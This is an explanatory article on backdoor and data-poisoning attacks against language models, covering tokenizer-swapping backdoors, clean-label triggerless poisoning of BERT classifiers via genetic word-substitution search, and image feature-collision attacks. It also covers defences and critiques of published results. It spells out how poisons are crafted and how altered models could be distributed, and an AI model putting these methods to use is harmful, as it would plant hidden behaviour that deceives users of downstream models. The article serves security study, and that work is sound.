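# Training-free and triggerless backdoor attacks on language models, and their practical limits

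## What a textual backdoor is, and what "training-free" and "triggerless" mean

A textual backdoor is a hidden change to a language model, or to the files and software around it, that makes the model produce an attacker's chosen output on selected inputs and leaves its output on all other inputs unchanged. For example, a spam filter with a backdoor might pass any message that contains a certain odd word and sort all other mail correctly. The odd word is the trigger, the input feature that activates the backdoor.

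Much of the early research dealt with images. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe the classic case, in which Gu and colleagues made a traffic-sign classifier mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever they had a yellow sticker. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea back further, to work by Geigel in 2013. Many attacks on text copied this method, using a strange word instead of a sticker. When the attacker puts the word into a sentence, the model gives the wrong answer.

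Two later attacks each drop part of that recipe. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2021) added correctly labelled sentences to the training data so that a model would misclassify one chosen sentence without anything being added to that sentence. In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) left the model's weights unchanged and altered its tokenizer, the component that turns text into numbers, so that the model received ordinary words as other words. Both groups presented their attack as harder to detect than the standard one. Judging that claim requires knowing where in a model each attack acts.

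### From a film review to a label

*Backdoor Learning for NLP* (Omar, 2023) reproduces an example from Azizi and colleagues that uses a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative. One review consists of a single sentence saying that a film "so graceless and devoid of merit" rarely comes along, and the classifier labels it negative with 91% confidence. The classifier is built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many of the experiments in this field use.

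The tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking others into fragments. It then replaces each token with a number, its token id, from a vocabulary table. Huang and colleagues give examples from BERT's table, where "Obama" is a single token with the id 8112, while "Pfizer" breaks into three tokens with the ids 1052, 8873 and 6290. The model receives only these integers, so if the table pairs a word with the wrong integer, no later step can check it against the original spelling.

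The model then looks up each id's embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. These vectors are set during training, and words used in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. BERT's layers mix the vectors of all the tokens in the sentence, so "merit" gets a different vector after "devoid of" than it does on its own. BERT also places a special marker at the start of every sentence, and the marker's output vector represents the whole sentence.

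These sentence vectors lie in a space called the feature space. The distance between two sentences with vectors g and h is the length of the difference g − h, and a smaller distance means the sentences are more similar. Two reviews that complain in different words should lie close together, and enthusiastic reviews should lie farther away.

A last layer converts the sentence vector into one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With a score n for negative and p for positive,

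P(negative) = exp(n) / (exp(n) + exp(p)).

In Omar's example, the negative score is 2.3 higher than the positive score, which gives the 91%. One can picture the last layer as a boundary in the feature space between negative and positive reviews. Gan and colleagues use the training data to shift that boundary around one sentence. Huang and colleagues leave the boundary where it is and change the vocabulary table, at the start of the process.

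### The standard backdoor and its two measures

Azizi and colleagues inserted the word "screenplay" into some of the negative reviews in a training set and relabelled those reviews as positive. A model trained on this data still classified the review of the graceless film as negative, but when "screenplay" was added to the middle of the sentence, it classified the review as positive with 95% confidence.

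Most attackers in the literature prefer a rarer string, such as "cf" or "bb". Sheng, Han and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* that a trigger that hardly ever occurs in normal text will not go off by accident. "Screenplay" is a poor trigger for film reviews by that standard, because ordinary reviews often contain the word.

The attacker has two goals, and Sheng and colleagues write them as a single quantity for training to minimise:

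average error on clean pairs (x, y) + average error on poisoned pairs (x*, t).

Here x is an ordinary text with its true label y, x* is a text with the trigger inserted, and t is the label the attacker wants. The first term keeps the model useful on ordinary text, so people keep using it. The second trains it to output t when the trigger is present. The formula is not limited to classifiers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities and corrects users who suggest a wrong one. When a certain short phrase precedes the question, the model instead agrees with whatever the user suggested.

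Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right after the attack. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. For the question-answering model, clean accuracy was about 0.88 and ASR was close to 1.00.

Gan and colleagues compared a clean film-review classifier with one that had a rare-word backdoor. The clean model labelled 92.3% of ordinary test sentences correctly. The backdoored model labelled 90.9% correctly, and it gave the attacker's label to every sentence that contained the trigger. An ordinary accuracy test could reveal only the difference of 14 reviews per 1,000, and someone who downloads only the backdoored model has no clean version to compare it with.

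The value of ASR depends on which inputs the tester counts. Suppose a tester inserts a trigger into 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, and the attacker's chosen label is "positive". A clean model that classifies 92% of each kind correctly and is unaffected by the trigger will label 8 of the negative and 92 of the positive reviews positive. Its ASR is therefore 50% even though there was no attack, but this falls to 8% if the tester counts only the negative reviews. For this reason, some researchers report what Sheng and colleagues call the label flip rate, which excludes texts that already belonged to the target label.

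The unit can also differ, so similar percentages from two papers may not be comparable. Gan and colleagues report ASR for their own attack as the share of 300 attempts that succeeded, each aimed at one sentence. Huang and colleagues report it as the share of sentences containing a trigger word that one altered model gets wrong. For sentiment, they also replace clean accuracy with AUC, which is roughly the chance that a model ranks a random positive text above a random negative one.

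### Why researchers looked for alternatives

The standard backdoor works well in the laboratory. Its weaknesses are how easily people or software can spot it and how much the attacker needs to carry it out.

An inserted "bb" reads oddly, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, can quantify this. In the film-review data that Gan and colleagues examined, perplexity averaged 235 for normal sentences and 478 for sentences with an inserted rare word. A defence called ONION exploits this difference by deleting words one at a time and checking whether the sentence becomes much more probable. Against a rare-word backdoor, it reduced the ASR from 100% to about 40%.

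People can also spot the flipped labels. Gan and colleagues had three annotators check samples from the poisoned training sets, and the annotators judged about a quarter of the labels wrong for the rare-word attack on film reviews. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by keeping every label correct. It is harder to do because the training data then contain no contradictions between text and label from which a model could learn the attacker's rule. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes it as underexplored for text.

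Song, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications*, point out that an attacker who has published a model cannot alter what other people type into it without hijacking their network connection. This is a good objection when the victim writes the text, but a weak one when the attacker does. Spammers write their own spam, and the author of a fake news story can add any word that will get it past a filter.

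Huang and colleagues object to the training itself because it takes time and data, changes a great many parameters, which someone may notice, and requires knowledge of machine learning that many attackers lack. The time and computing saved by avoiding training depend on the size of the model. Fine-tuning a BERT classifier on the roughly 6,900 sentences of the film-review set is a small job on a single graphics card, but fine-tuning a large current model takes considerably more.

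### Two separate properties

"Training-free" and "triggerless" answer different objections, and an attack can have either property without the other.

| | The attack works through training on poisoned data | The attack changes no weights |
|---|---|---|
| **The input must contain a trigger** | Standard backdoor: a rare word, usually with flipped labels | Huang and colleagues: ordinary words act as triggers |
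| **No trigger at all** | Gan and colleagues: one chosen sentence, correctly labelled poison | Nearest case: a rule in the software that matches one exact sentence |

The last cell is hard to fill properly because someone who alters a tokenizer or serving software has to write a rule for which inputs the change applies to. Whatever that rule matches is by definition a trigger, even if it is a whole sentence. Training can single out a sentence without such a rule because it moves the model's decision boundary in the feature space.

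"Triggerless" also has a looser sense, which makes the distinctions in the table less clear. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), a study of attacks on image classifiers, uses the word for poisoning that requires no modification of the input when the model is in use. By that test, the text attack by Huang and colleagues would count as triggerless, since people write words like "good" or "food" without any help from an attacker. But the words are still triggers, and Huang and colleagues call them that. Song and colleagues group this attack with the one by Gan and colleagues as needing no manipulation of the input, but they call only the latter "triggerless". Of the two, only the attack by Gan and colleagues is triggerless in the strict sense of having no trigger at all.

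It is disputed whether the attack by Gan and colleagues is also a backdoor. Cinà and colleagues divide data poisoning into indiscriminate attacks, which lower overall accuracy, targeted attacks, which cause an error on a particular sample, and backdoor attacks, which cause an error on any sample containing the trigger. Under this scheme, an attack on one chosen sentence is targeted poisoning. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) also suggests that the attack is not a backdoor, because it distinguishes backdoors from other poisoning by the attacker's limited access to inputs when the model is used, and Gan and colleagues assume no such access.

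Sheng and colleagues nevertheless list the attack among backdoors. They say data poisoning makes a model work badly in general, while a backdoor leaves it working normally except where the attacker wants otherwise. By that definition, an attack that makes the model fail on only one sentence is a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* also counts "triggerless strategies" among textual backdoors.

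Both usages are defensible, but "backdoor" suggests something the attacker can reuse, such as a rare-word trigger that works in any sentence. The attack by Gan and colleagues has no such trigger and works only on a target fixed before training begins.

The word "trigger" now has a broader meaning than it used to. *You Are the Trigger* cites attacks in which the trigger is the act of fine-tuning the model, or a set of short strings scattered over a conversation. Under a definition this broad, the target sentence itself could count as a trigger, and hardly any attack would be triggerless.

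### Who has to control what

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) lists three ways to plant a backdoor: poison part of the training data, control the training procedure, or modify a finished model directly. An attacker can plant a standard backdoor in any of these ways, for example by adding poisoned sentences to a dataset that others download, or by training the model and publishing it. Either way, the trigger must still appear in the model's input text later.

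Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the published model files but has no access to the training data. The attacker takes a public model, replaces its tokenizer without changing the weights, and uploads the result to a repository such as Hugging Face. The attack works only if the victim downloads this copy and loads the tokenizer that comes with it. A year earlier, Sheng and colleagues had defined backdoors as inserted during training, which excludes this kind of attack.

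Huang and colleagues also consider an attacker who offers the altered model as a web service or an extension. Users then see no files, and the attacker controls the serving software. This gives the attacker a much stronger position and makes the altered tokenizer less interesting, because whoever runs a service can return any answer they like, even without a backdoor in the model.

In the attack Gan and colleagues describe, the attacker must be able to tamper with the training data, and the victim trains the model. The attacker does not touch the model files or the serving software, and adds nothing to the text that the model later classifies. But they must know the exact target sentence before training starts, because they build the poison around it. They also need a model to measure distances between sentences. Gan and colleagues used a BERT fine-tuned on the clean version of the victim's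 own training set, which assumes that the attacker has that set. An attacker without it would have to collect similar data, train a substitute model, and hope that poison made for the substitute also works on the real one, as Cinà and colleagues describe for poisoning in general.

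## An experiment with correctly labelled poison aimed at one sentence

Gan and colleagues presented their attack in July 2022 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. If the target sentence is a negative film review and the wanted label is "positive", the attacker needs a few dozen sentences that a person would call positive but that BERT places close to the negative review in the feature space.

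### Choosing and editing the sentences

The attacker first uses a BERT fine-tuned on the clean training set to compute a vector for the target and for every training sentence. From the training sentences that have the label they want the target to get, they keep the 300 nearest to the target. These base sentences come from the training set, so they are on topic, read naturally and already have correct labels.

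They may still lie far from the target. Fine-tuning moves sentences with different labels apart, and a small training set may contain no positive sentence near a given negative one. The attacker therefore edits each base sentence by swapping words for near-synonyms. For a base sentence x, the aim is to find an edited version x′ whose vector is as close as possible to the target's vector, under two conditions:

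similarity(x′, x) ≥ δ and perplexity(x′) ≤ ε.

Minimising the distance or its square leads to the same sentence. The floor δ keeps the meaning near the original, so that the label stays correct, and the ceiling ε keeps the text fluent. To compute perplexity, one takes the probability P that a language model gives each of the n tokens in a text, given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ) / n).

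A text of two tokens with probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000 has a perplexity of 100, the same as if each token had been one of 100 equally likely options.

Gan and colleagues' pseudo-code has no step that checks either condition, so the method seems to rely mostly on the choice of replacement words to meet them. BERT was trained to guess hidden words, so the attacker hides a word and takes BERT's 60 most probable guesses. These fit the grammar but include opposites, since "good" and "bad" fit the same gap. The attacker then removes opposites using a second set of word vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms. This filter is imperfect, and in one published example from AG's News, "developing nations" became "developed nations".

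### Why the attacker has to search

Words cannot be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so an attacker poisoning text cannot simply follow the gradient, which measures how each small change affects the distance to the target. The attacker can compute how the embedding of "freshness" should move to bring the sentence nearer to the target, but the resulting vector would almost certainly not belong to any word. Trying every combination of words is also infeasible. With 60 candidates per word, a sentence of 19 words, the average length in the film-review data, has about 6 × 10³³ versions.

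Gradients can still be useful for text. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) used a gradient-based procedure to craft 50 training examples that made a sentiment model frequently predict "positive" for texts containing "James Bond", although none of the examples mentioned the name. The name is a trigger, so this attack does not contradict the claim by Gan and colleagues to the first triggerless attack on text, but it does mean that concealed text poison existed before their work.

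Gan and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly combines the better ones. It starts by scoring the words in the base sentence. The algorithm hides each word in turn and measures the effect on the distance to the target:

score of a word = distance with the word − distance with the word hidden.

A high score means that a word keeps the sentence far from the target. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the algorithm draws a word to replace, usually one with a high score. It tries every candidate replacement and keeps the one that brings the sentence closest to the target. Repeating this process produces a population of sentences that each differ from the base sentence in one word. The draw is random because always taking the highest-scoring word would produce the same sentence every time.

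The algorithm then picks two sentences at random from the population, with a higher chance of picking those nearer to the target, and builds a new one by randomly taking the word at each position from one parent or the other. The new sentence can inherit the changes of both parents, so the largest possible number of changed words doubles with each round, from one to two, four and eight. No new words enter after the first population, so every position holds either its original word or one that BERT predicted for it. Gan and colleagues rely on these predictions to keep the sentences grammatical. After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns the sentence closest to the target that it found.

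The printed pseudo-code applies softmax to the distances, which would favour the sentences farthest from the target. The accompanying text describes the opposite, so the pseudo-code is probably missing a minus sign, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to correct this.

### Why a nearby sentence changes the target's label

Suppose that BERT's sentence vectors are fixed and that training changes only the last layer. With two labels, only the difference between their scores matters. This difference is the logit:

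logit = w·h + b.

Here h is the sentence vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The probability of "positive" is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit)), so the classifier chooses "positive" when the logit is above zero.

Now the model trains for one step on a poison sentence with vector h and the label "positive". The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −log p. Its gradient is −(1 − p)h for the weights and −(1 − p) for b, which matches the expression that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, give for this kind of classifier. A training step moves against the gradient by an amount that the learning rate η sets. It therefore adds η(1 − p)h to w and η(1 − p) to b. If the target has the vector h_t, its logit rises by

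η × (1 − p) × (h·h_t + 1).

Here, p is the probability the model assigns to "positive" for the poison just before the step. If the last layer has separate weights for each label, the step changes both scores, which doubles the rise but alters nothing else.

The attacker's editing affects both brackets. The factor 1 − p is large when the model currently gets the poison wrong. The dot product is related to distance by

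squared distance = h·h + h_t·h_t − 2(h·h_t),

so among vectors of equal length, the one nearest to the target has the largest dot product with it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. The feature space has two dimensions, the weights are w = (2, 0), the bias is b = 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The target lies at (−1, 1), so its logit is −2 and its predicted probability of being positive is 12%.

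| | Base sentence | The same sentence after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Vector h | (1.5, 1) | (−0.8, 1) |
| Squared distance to the target | 6.25 | 0.04 |
| p, probability of "positive" | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| h·h_t + 1 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Rise in the target's logit from one step | 0.002 | 0.233 |

Editing the sentence makes its push on the target about a hundred times larger, mostly by increasing 1 − p. The model already classified the base sentence correctly and with confidence, so training on it changed very little. The edited sentence is still positive to a human reader, but the model classifies it as negative. Training to correct this error also raises the target's logit. If nothing counteracted this effect, twelve steps on this one sentence would raise the logit above zero.

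In real training, the clean sentences counteract the poison. Each sentence labelled negative lowers the target's logit by η × p × (h·h_t + 1), where p is again the probability of "positive". A clean negative sentence at (−1.2, 1) has a p of 0.08 and lowers the target's logit by 0.027, so at first one poison outweighs almost nine such sentences. The clean sentences have more effect as the boundary moves towards them and the model becomes less sure of them. Koh and Liang call this opposing effect the "resistance" of the other training points. A successful poison is an outlier with a high loss, and they note that such points have more influence and can dominate a model's parameters.

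Every training step adds or subtracts one such term, so the target's final logit is its starting value plus a sum over the training examples. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derive a similar sum for a finished network. When training changes more than the last layer, an approximation replaces the exact formula. According to Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, one step on a training example lowers the loss on another by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of their loss gradients. On a small handwritten-digit classifier, this estimate had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the same first-order argument as the basis for tracing a prediction to training data this way.

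Correctly labelled examples can interfere with one another without any attacker. Garima and colleagues trained a classifier to sort encyclopedia articles into 14 categories and looked at the article on Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain, which belongs in the category of office holders. The three training articles that pushed the classifier hardest away from that label were about a poet and politician, a pop singer and politician, and a musician whose father was a politician, all correctly labelled as artists. Gan and colleagues produce this kind of interference on purpose.

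Koh and Liang had already done so with images. They took a network that told dogs from fish, froze everything except its top layer, and trained that layer on 1,800 images. They then attacked 591 test images separately. Imperceptible changes to one training image flipped the model's answer for 57% of the test images, and changing ten training images flipped it for all but one.

### Six published examples

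Gan and colleagues print six base sentences with their edited versions. The first, from the film reviews, praises the comedy *Kissing Jessica Stein* for bringing freshness and spirit to its genre. Changing seven words cut its distance from the target from 284.5 to 17.8, slightly below the 19.7 of the closest training sentence.

These are probably squared distances. A plain distance of 284.5 between two vectors of 768 numbers, the length BERT-Base uses, would require a typical difference of about 10 per number, but BERT rescales its output so that most numbers are around 1 in size. After taking square roots, the poison started at a distance of 16.9 and ended at 4.2, so it had to move a long way to get slightly closer than the nearest training sentence, at 4.4.

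It is also unclear which training sentences were considered when finding the "closest" one. In one example from OLID, the base sentence was 26.5 from the target before editing, but the closest training sentence is listed at 29.8. The base sentence is itself in the training set, so 29.8 can't be the minimum over the whole set. The figures would make sense if "closest" meant the closest sentence with the target's label. In that case, each of the six poisons ended up nearer to the target than any clean sentence that could help the model label it correctly.

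The first of the six examples shows the largest reduction in distance. In the others, editing reduced it by 21% to 68%. The edited texts are readable but sometimes odd. "Freshness" became "sexiness", and "Seattle" in the film title *Sleepless in Seattle* became "Vancouver". Another review began by calling its film one of the year's funniest but also curiously depressing, and editing changed this to "classiest" and "uninspiring". The label is still "positive", though a careful annotator might hesitate over both versions. Mixed reviews like this may help the attacker, since Koh and Liang found that ambiguous training images, on which their model had low confidence, were effective to attack.

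### Results on three datasets

Gan and colleagues used training sets of about 6,900 film reviews from SST-2, about 11,900 social media posts from OLID, labelled offensive or not offensive, and about 108,000 texts from AG's News, which has four topics. The wanted labels were "positive", "not offensive" and "World", respectively. They attacked two sizes of BERT, Base with about 110 million parameters and Large with about 340 million. For each combination, they averaged the clean accuracy over the 300 attempts.

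| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy, no attack (%) | Clean accuracy, after attack (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT-Base | 92.3 | 89.7 | 98.0 |
| SST-2 | BERT-Large | 93.1 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| OLID | BERT-Base | 84.1 | 83.1 | 99.0 |
| OLID | BERT-Large | 83.8 | 82.5 | 100 |
| AG's News | BERT-Base | 93.6 | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| AG's News | BERT-Large | 93.5 | 90.1 | 96.7 |

The attack almost always worked in this setting. About 40 poisons were enough for a success rate near 100% on SST-2. The poisons made up about 0.7% of the training data for SST-2 (roughly 50 texts), 0.4% for OLID (roughly 50) and 0.3% for AG's News (roughly 300).

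AG's News was the hardest case. Gan and colleagues suspect this is because it has a larger training set and four labels. The effect of a larger training set fits the formula, since more clean texts near the target mean more resistance. Koh and Liang also expected attacks to become harder as training sets grow. On AG's News with BERT-Base, all four attacks with triggers that Gan and colleagues used for comparison reached at least 99.6%.

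Two of the success rates, 99.1% and 92.8%, do not match any whole number of successes out of 300, so the number of attempts may have been different. With 300 attempts, a rate of 98% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the small differences between the two BERT sizes on SST-2 and OLID mean little. It also matters how Gan and colleagues picked the targets, because the clean BERT-Base model already misclassifies 7.7% of the SST-2 test sentences. Any of those sentences among the targets would count as successes even if the poison had no effect. Even if all of these errors were among the successes, the attack would still account for most of the 98%.

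The attacked models lose 1.0 to 3.4 points of clean accuracy, but the poison probably did not cause the loss. When Gan and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples, clean accuracy stayed stable, as expected when those examples make up so little of the data. Their training setup may be a better explanation, since they froze most of the network and chose the learning rate to suit the attack. Separating the two effects would require training a clean model in exactly the same way.

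### Checks of the labels and the writing

Gan and colleagues compared the poisons from their triggerless attack with sentences containing an inserted rare word and sentences rewritten to follow a particular grammatical structure. The annotators who found so many wrong labels in the rare-word attack checked 300 examples. They judged 100% of the triggerless attack's labels correct on SST-2 and OLID, and 99% on AG's News. For the rewritten sentences, they judged 90% correct on SST-2, 93% on OLID and 83% on AG's News. The rare-word attack did worst on all three datasets.

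These 300 examples may not all have been poisons. Gan and colleagues say they drew them from "the poisoned training set", and they explain the good result partly by the small number of poisons their attack needs. That number would matter only if the annotators saw poisons and clean sentences mixed together. A random sample of 300 from SST-2 with 40 poisons added would contain about two poisons, so a score of 100% would be little evidence about their labels. If the sample contained only poisons, the result is strong evidence that the labels are clean.

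In a second test, Gan and colleagues checked whether people could spot the edited sentences. They mixed 40 poisons with 160 clean sentences and had three annotators mark each one as written by a human or a machine. They scored the answers with macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 combines the share of a class that the annotator found with the share of their guesses for that class that were right. A lower score is better for the attacker. The triggerless attack scored 56.7 on SST-2, 50.9 on OLID and 68.3 on AG's News, while the rare-word attack scored between 81 and 87.

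An annotator who labelled a random 20% of the sentences machine-written would score about 50. The annotators therefore did no better than chance on OLID and only a little better on SST-2, but on AG's News they could often identify the machine-written sentences. The news texts average 38 words, against 19 for the film reviews, which gives the search more words to change and a reader more chances to notice a strange one.

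Automatic measures gave similar results. Under GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, the poisons had an average perplexity of 213 on SST-2, compared with 235 for normal sentences. The gap was much wider on OLID, at 379 against 1,226, probably because social media posts are full of unusual spellings while the attacker's search favours fluent text. On AG's News the poisons were less fluent than the normal texts, at 245 against 188. Discarding the most improbable sentences from SST-2 or OLID would therefore remove mostly genuine ones.

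### What the experiment grants the attacker

During the poisoned training, Gan and colleagues froze the pre-trained language model and trained only the layer on top of it. The formula for the logit holds exactly in this setting. People who use BERT often train all of its layers, which changes the vectors h and h_t at every step. The network could then learn to move the poison away from the target and classify both correctly, and the attack would fail. The method comes from image research, where *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) describes Poison Frogs, the first clean-label attack, as aimed mainly at victims who train a linear layer on a feature extractor that the attacker knows completely.

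Gan and colleagues do not say whether the victim's frozen model in the text experiment is the same fine-tuned BERT that the attacker uses to measure distances or the original BERT released by Google. The first seems more likely, because a single layer on top of the original BERT would usually do worse than 89.7% on SST-2. If so, the attacker optimised the poison against the exact vectors that the victim would use. A real attacker could arrange this by publishing the fine-tuned model and waiting for someone to build on it, but would then need influence over both the model and the training data.

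Tuning the learning rate to suit the attack is a more unusual concession. Gan and colleagues tuned it separately for each dataset to get a high attack success rate, while trying to keep the loss of clean accuracy below about two points. In practice the victim sets the learning rate, and has no reason to choose one that helps an attack.

In the invented example above, suppose the training set contains 40 copies of the edited sentence and the victim trains in batches of 32, as Gan and colleagues did. Each step then averages 32 gradients, which divides the push of a single poison by 32. If we ignore the clean sentences, the target's label changes after a little more than nine passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1, and after a little more than two at 0.4. A victim who stops after three passes would be safe at the lower rate but not at the higher one. A higher rate strengthens the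 resistance of the clean sentences just as much, so it does not by itself make the poison outweigh them, but it determines how far the last layer has moved by the time training ends.

Unlike in most other poisoning attacks, the attacker does not have to control the labels. If they can get their sentences into a collection of unlabelled text, honest annotators will probably give those sentences the label the attacker wants. This makes the attack more plausible on data gathered from the web.

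Gan and colleagues state that the method works for only one target sentence, so an attacker who wants to change the label of a second sentence has to repeat the procedure with new poisons. Most later work on clean-label attacks still uses a trigger. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) studies five prominent attacks in clean-label form, and each uses a different kind of trigger: an added sentence, an added word, a grammatical structure, a writing style, or a group of words that already occur more often with one label.

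## Whether such poison works outside its original set-up

Gan and colleagues tested their poison on a victim who freezes BERT and trains only the layer above it. Most evidence on how such poison performs in other set-ups comes from image classifiers, for which researchers first developed the method.

### Feature collision in images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, call the technique a feature collision. The attacker takes a base image b from the class they want the target to get, and looks for a poison image x that minimises

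‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

t is the target image, and f is the network up to its last layer, so f(x) is the vector for x in the feature space. The first term pulls the poison towards the target in that space. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to those of the base image, so that a person still gives it the base image's label. β sets the balance between the two terms. For text, Gan and colleagues kept the first term but replaced the second with a rule that words could only be swapped for near-synonyms, along with limits on how much the meaning and fluency could change.

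Shafahi and colleagues first used the same dog-and-fish task as Koh and Liang, with a frozen network and a newly trained last layer. They attacked 1,099 test images one at a time, using one poison image for each, and every attack succeeded. Accuracy on the other images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. Retraining rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees, enough to put the poison and the neighbouring target on the wrong side.

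Shafahi and colleagues point out that their perfect score depends on the size of the task. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. In the text experiment, BERT-Base's sentence vectors have only 768 numbers and SST-2 has about 6,900 training sentences, so the last layer may misclassify some of them. This could partly explain why Gan and colleagues needed dozens of poisons per target.

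The attack failed when Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and made a poisoned frog image whose feature vector was close to an airplane's. Training changed the early layers until the poisoned frog's vector was back among the other frogs, while the airplane stayed with the airplanes and the decision boundary barely moved. The poison had exploited a flaw in how the network computed features, and training on the poison with its correct label repaired that flaw.

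To get round this, they blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into every poison and made the poisons from many different base images. The network could then no longer easily separate the poisons from the target, and training pulled the target into the wrong class along with them. With 50 poisons, about 60% of attacks made the network label a bird as a dog. Attacks meant to get airplanes labelled as frogs succeeded 53% of the time on random airplanes and 70% of the time on those the network had been least sure about. The attack needed the collision, the faint copy and the variety of base images together.

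### Retests under common conditions

According to Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, researchers had until then demonstrated clean-label attacks only where the attacker knew the victim's model completely. The convex polytope attack in that paper uses several poisons whose vectors surround the target, so that the target's vector is a weighted average of theirs:

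h_t = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + c_k h_k,

where no weight c is negative and the weights add up to 1. The target's logit is then the same weighted average of the poisons' logits:

w·h_t + b = c₁(w·h₁ + b) + … + c_k(w·h_k + b).

If the last layer learns to give every poison a logit above zero, it must also give the target a logit above zero, even if no poison lies close to the target. This holds exactly only while the feature vectors stay fixed.

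Schwarzschild and colleagues retested both attacks on CIFAR-10. They first reproduced each original set-up, then changed one condition at a time, usually with 100 trials per condition and randomly chosen targets.

| Change to the original set-up | Feature collision, success (%) | Convex polytope, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 |
| Victim normalises the images and trains on mirrored and cropped copies | 42 | 37 |
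| The same, with a different training algorithm (SGD instead of Adam) | 51 | 12 |
| Attacker may change pixels only slightly | 7 | 80 |
| Network pre-trained on a different set of images | 16 | 100 |
| Victim's network differs from the attacker's | 4 | 16 |
| Target image mirrored when the model is in use | 7 | 40 |

Feature collision lost at least 40 points under every change. The convex polytope attack still worked well under two of the changes, but both attacks did badly when the attacker had prepared the poison on a different type of network.

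The two studies disagree even on the original set-up. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that feature collision got airplanes labelled as frogs 80% of the time, while Shafahi and colleagues had reported 53%. Both groups used 50 poisons and trained all the layers, but Schwarzschild's group made twice as many passes through the data, which may explain part of the gap.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set common rules for all attacks, including a tight limit on pixel changes. In one test, the victim froze a pre-trained network and trained a new last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other, the victim trained a network from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned.

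| Attack | Frozen network, known to the attacker (%) | Frozen network, unknown to the attacker (%) | Trained from scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 |

The paper's appendix gives lower figures than this table for the first two attacks on a known network, 16% and 24%, so small differences in the table mean little. For Bullseye Polytope, the strongest attack on a frozen network, the drop from known to unknown networks is much larger than the gap between the appendix and the table.

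Witches' Brew did best against networks trained from scratch. It chooses poisons whose effect on training resembles that of training on the target with the wrong label, rather than using feature collision. *MetaPoison* (2020) also approximates the training process, and claims the first successful clean-label poisoning of image networks trained from scratch.

The low rates against unknown networks partly reflect the small number of poisons. When Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed 250 poisons among the 2,500 images (10%) and prepared them on several networks at once, feature collision succeeded in 69% of attacks on an unknown network. Few attackers could place that many. The researchers searched Google Images for each of the ten classes and found that no source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results. Someone who controlled a source with 14 results for one class could poison about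 1.4% of a ten-class training set collected this way.

### What carries over to text

All these success rates are for photographs and cannot be converted into rates for sentences. Some of the conditions, such as the limit on pixel changes or the mirrored training images, have no close equivalent in text. Training from scratch is also unusual for text classifiers, which mostly start from a pre-trained model such as BERT.

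The difference between frozen and trainable layers should matter for text as well, because its explanation does not involve pixels. The search that Gan and colleagues use has nothing like the faint copy of the target that made the image attack work. An attacker might try to reuse words from the target sentence, but would have to avoid making the label wrong. A few passes at a low learning rate might also not move BERT's vectors far enough to protect the victim, and only an experiment could settle this.

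Not knowing the victim's network may matter less with text. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested poisons on networks with a different architecture from the attacker's. But many text classifiers are fine-tuned from the same few public models, so an attacker who guesses the right one starts with the same weights as the victim.

Attacks on text may also survive changes to the target better than attacks on images do. When Gan and colleagues translated their target sentences into German and back to test a defence, the attack's success rate fell by only about ten points. By contrast, mirroring the target image lowered feature collision's success rate by 85 points.

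### Poison that never mentions its trigger phrase

Wallace and colleagues tested concealed poison on text models that the victim trains after the poisoning. Their method builds on the one in *MetaPoison*. It simulates one training step on a candidate poison,

θ′ = θ − η × (gradient of the training loss),

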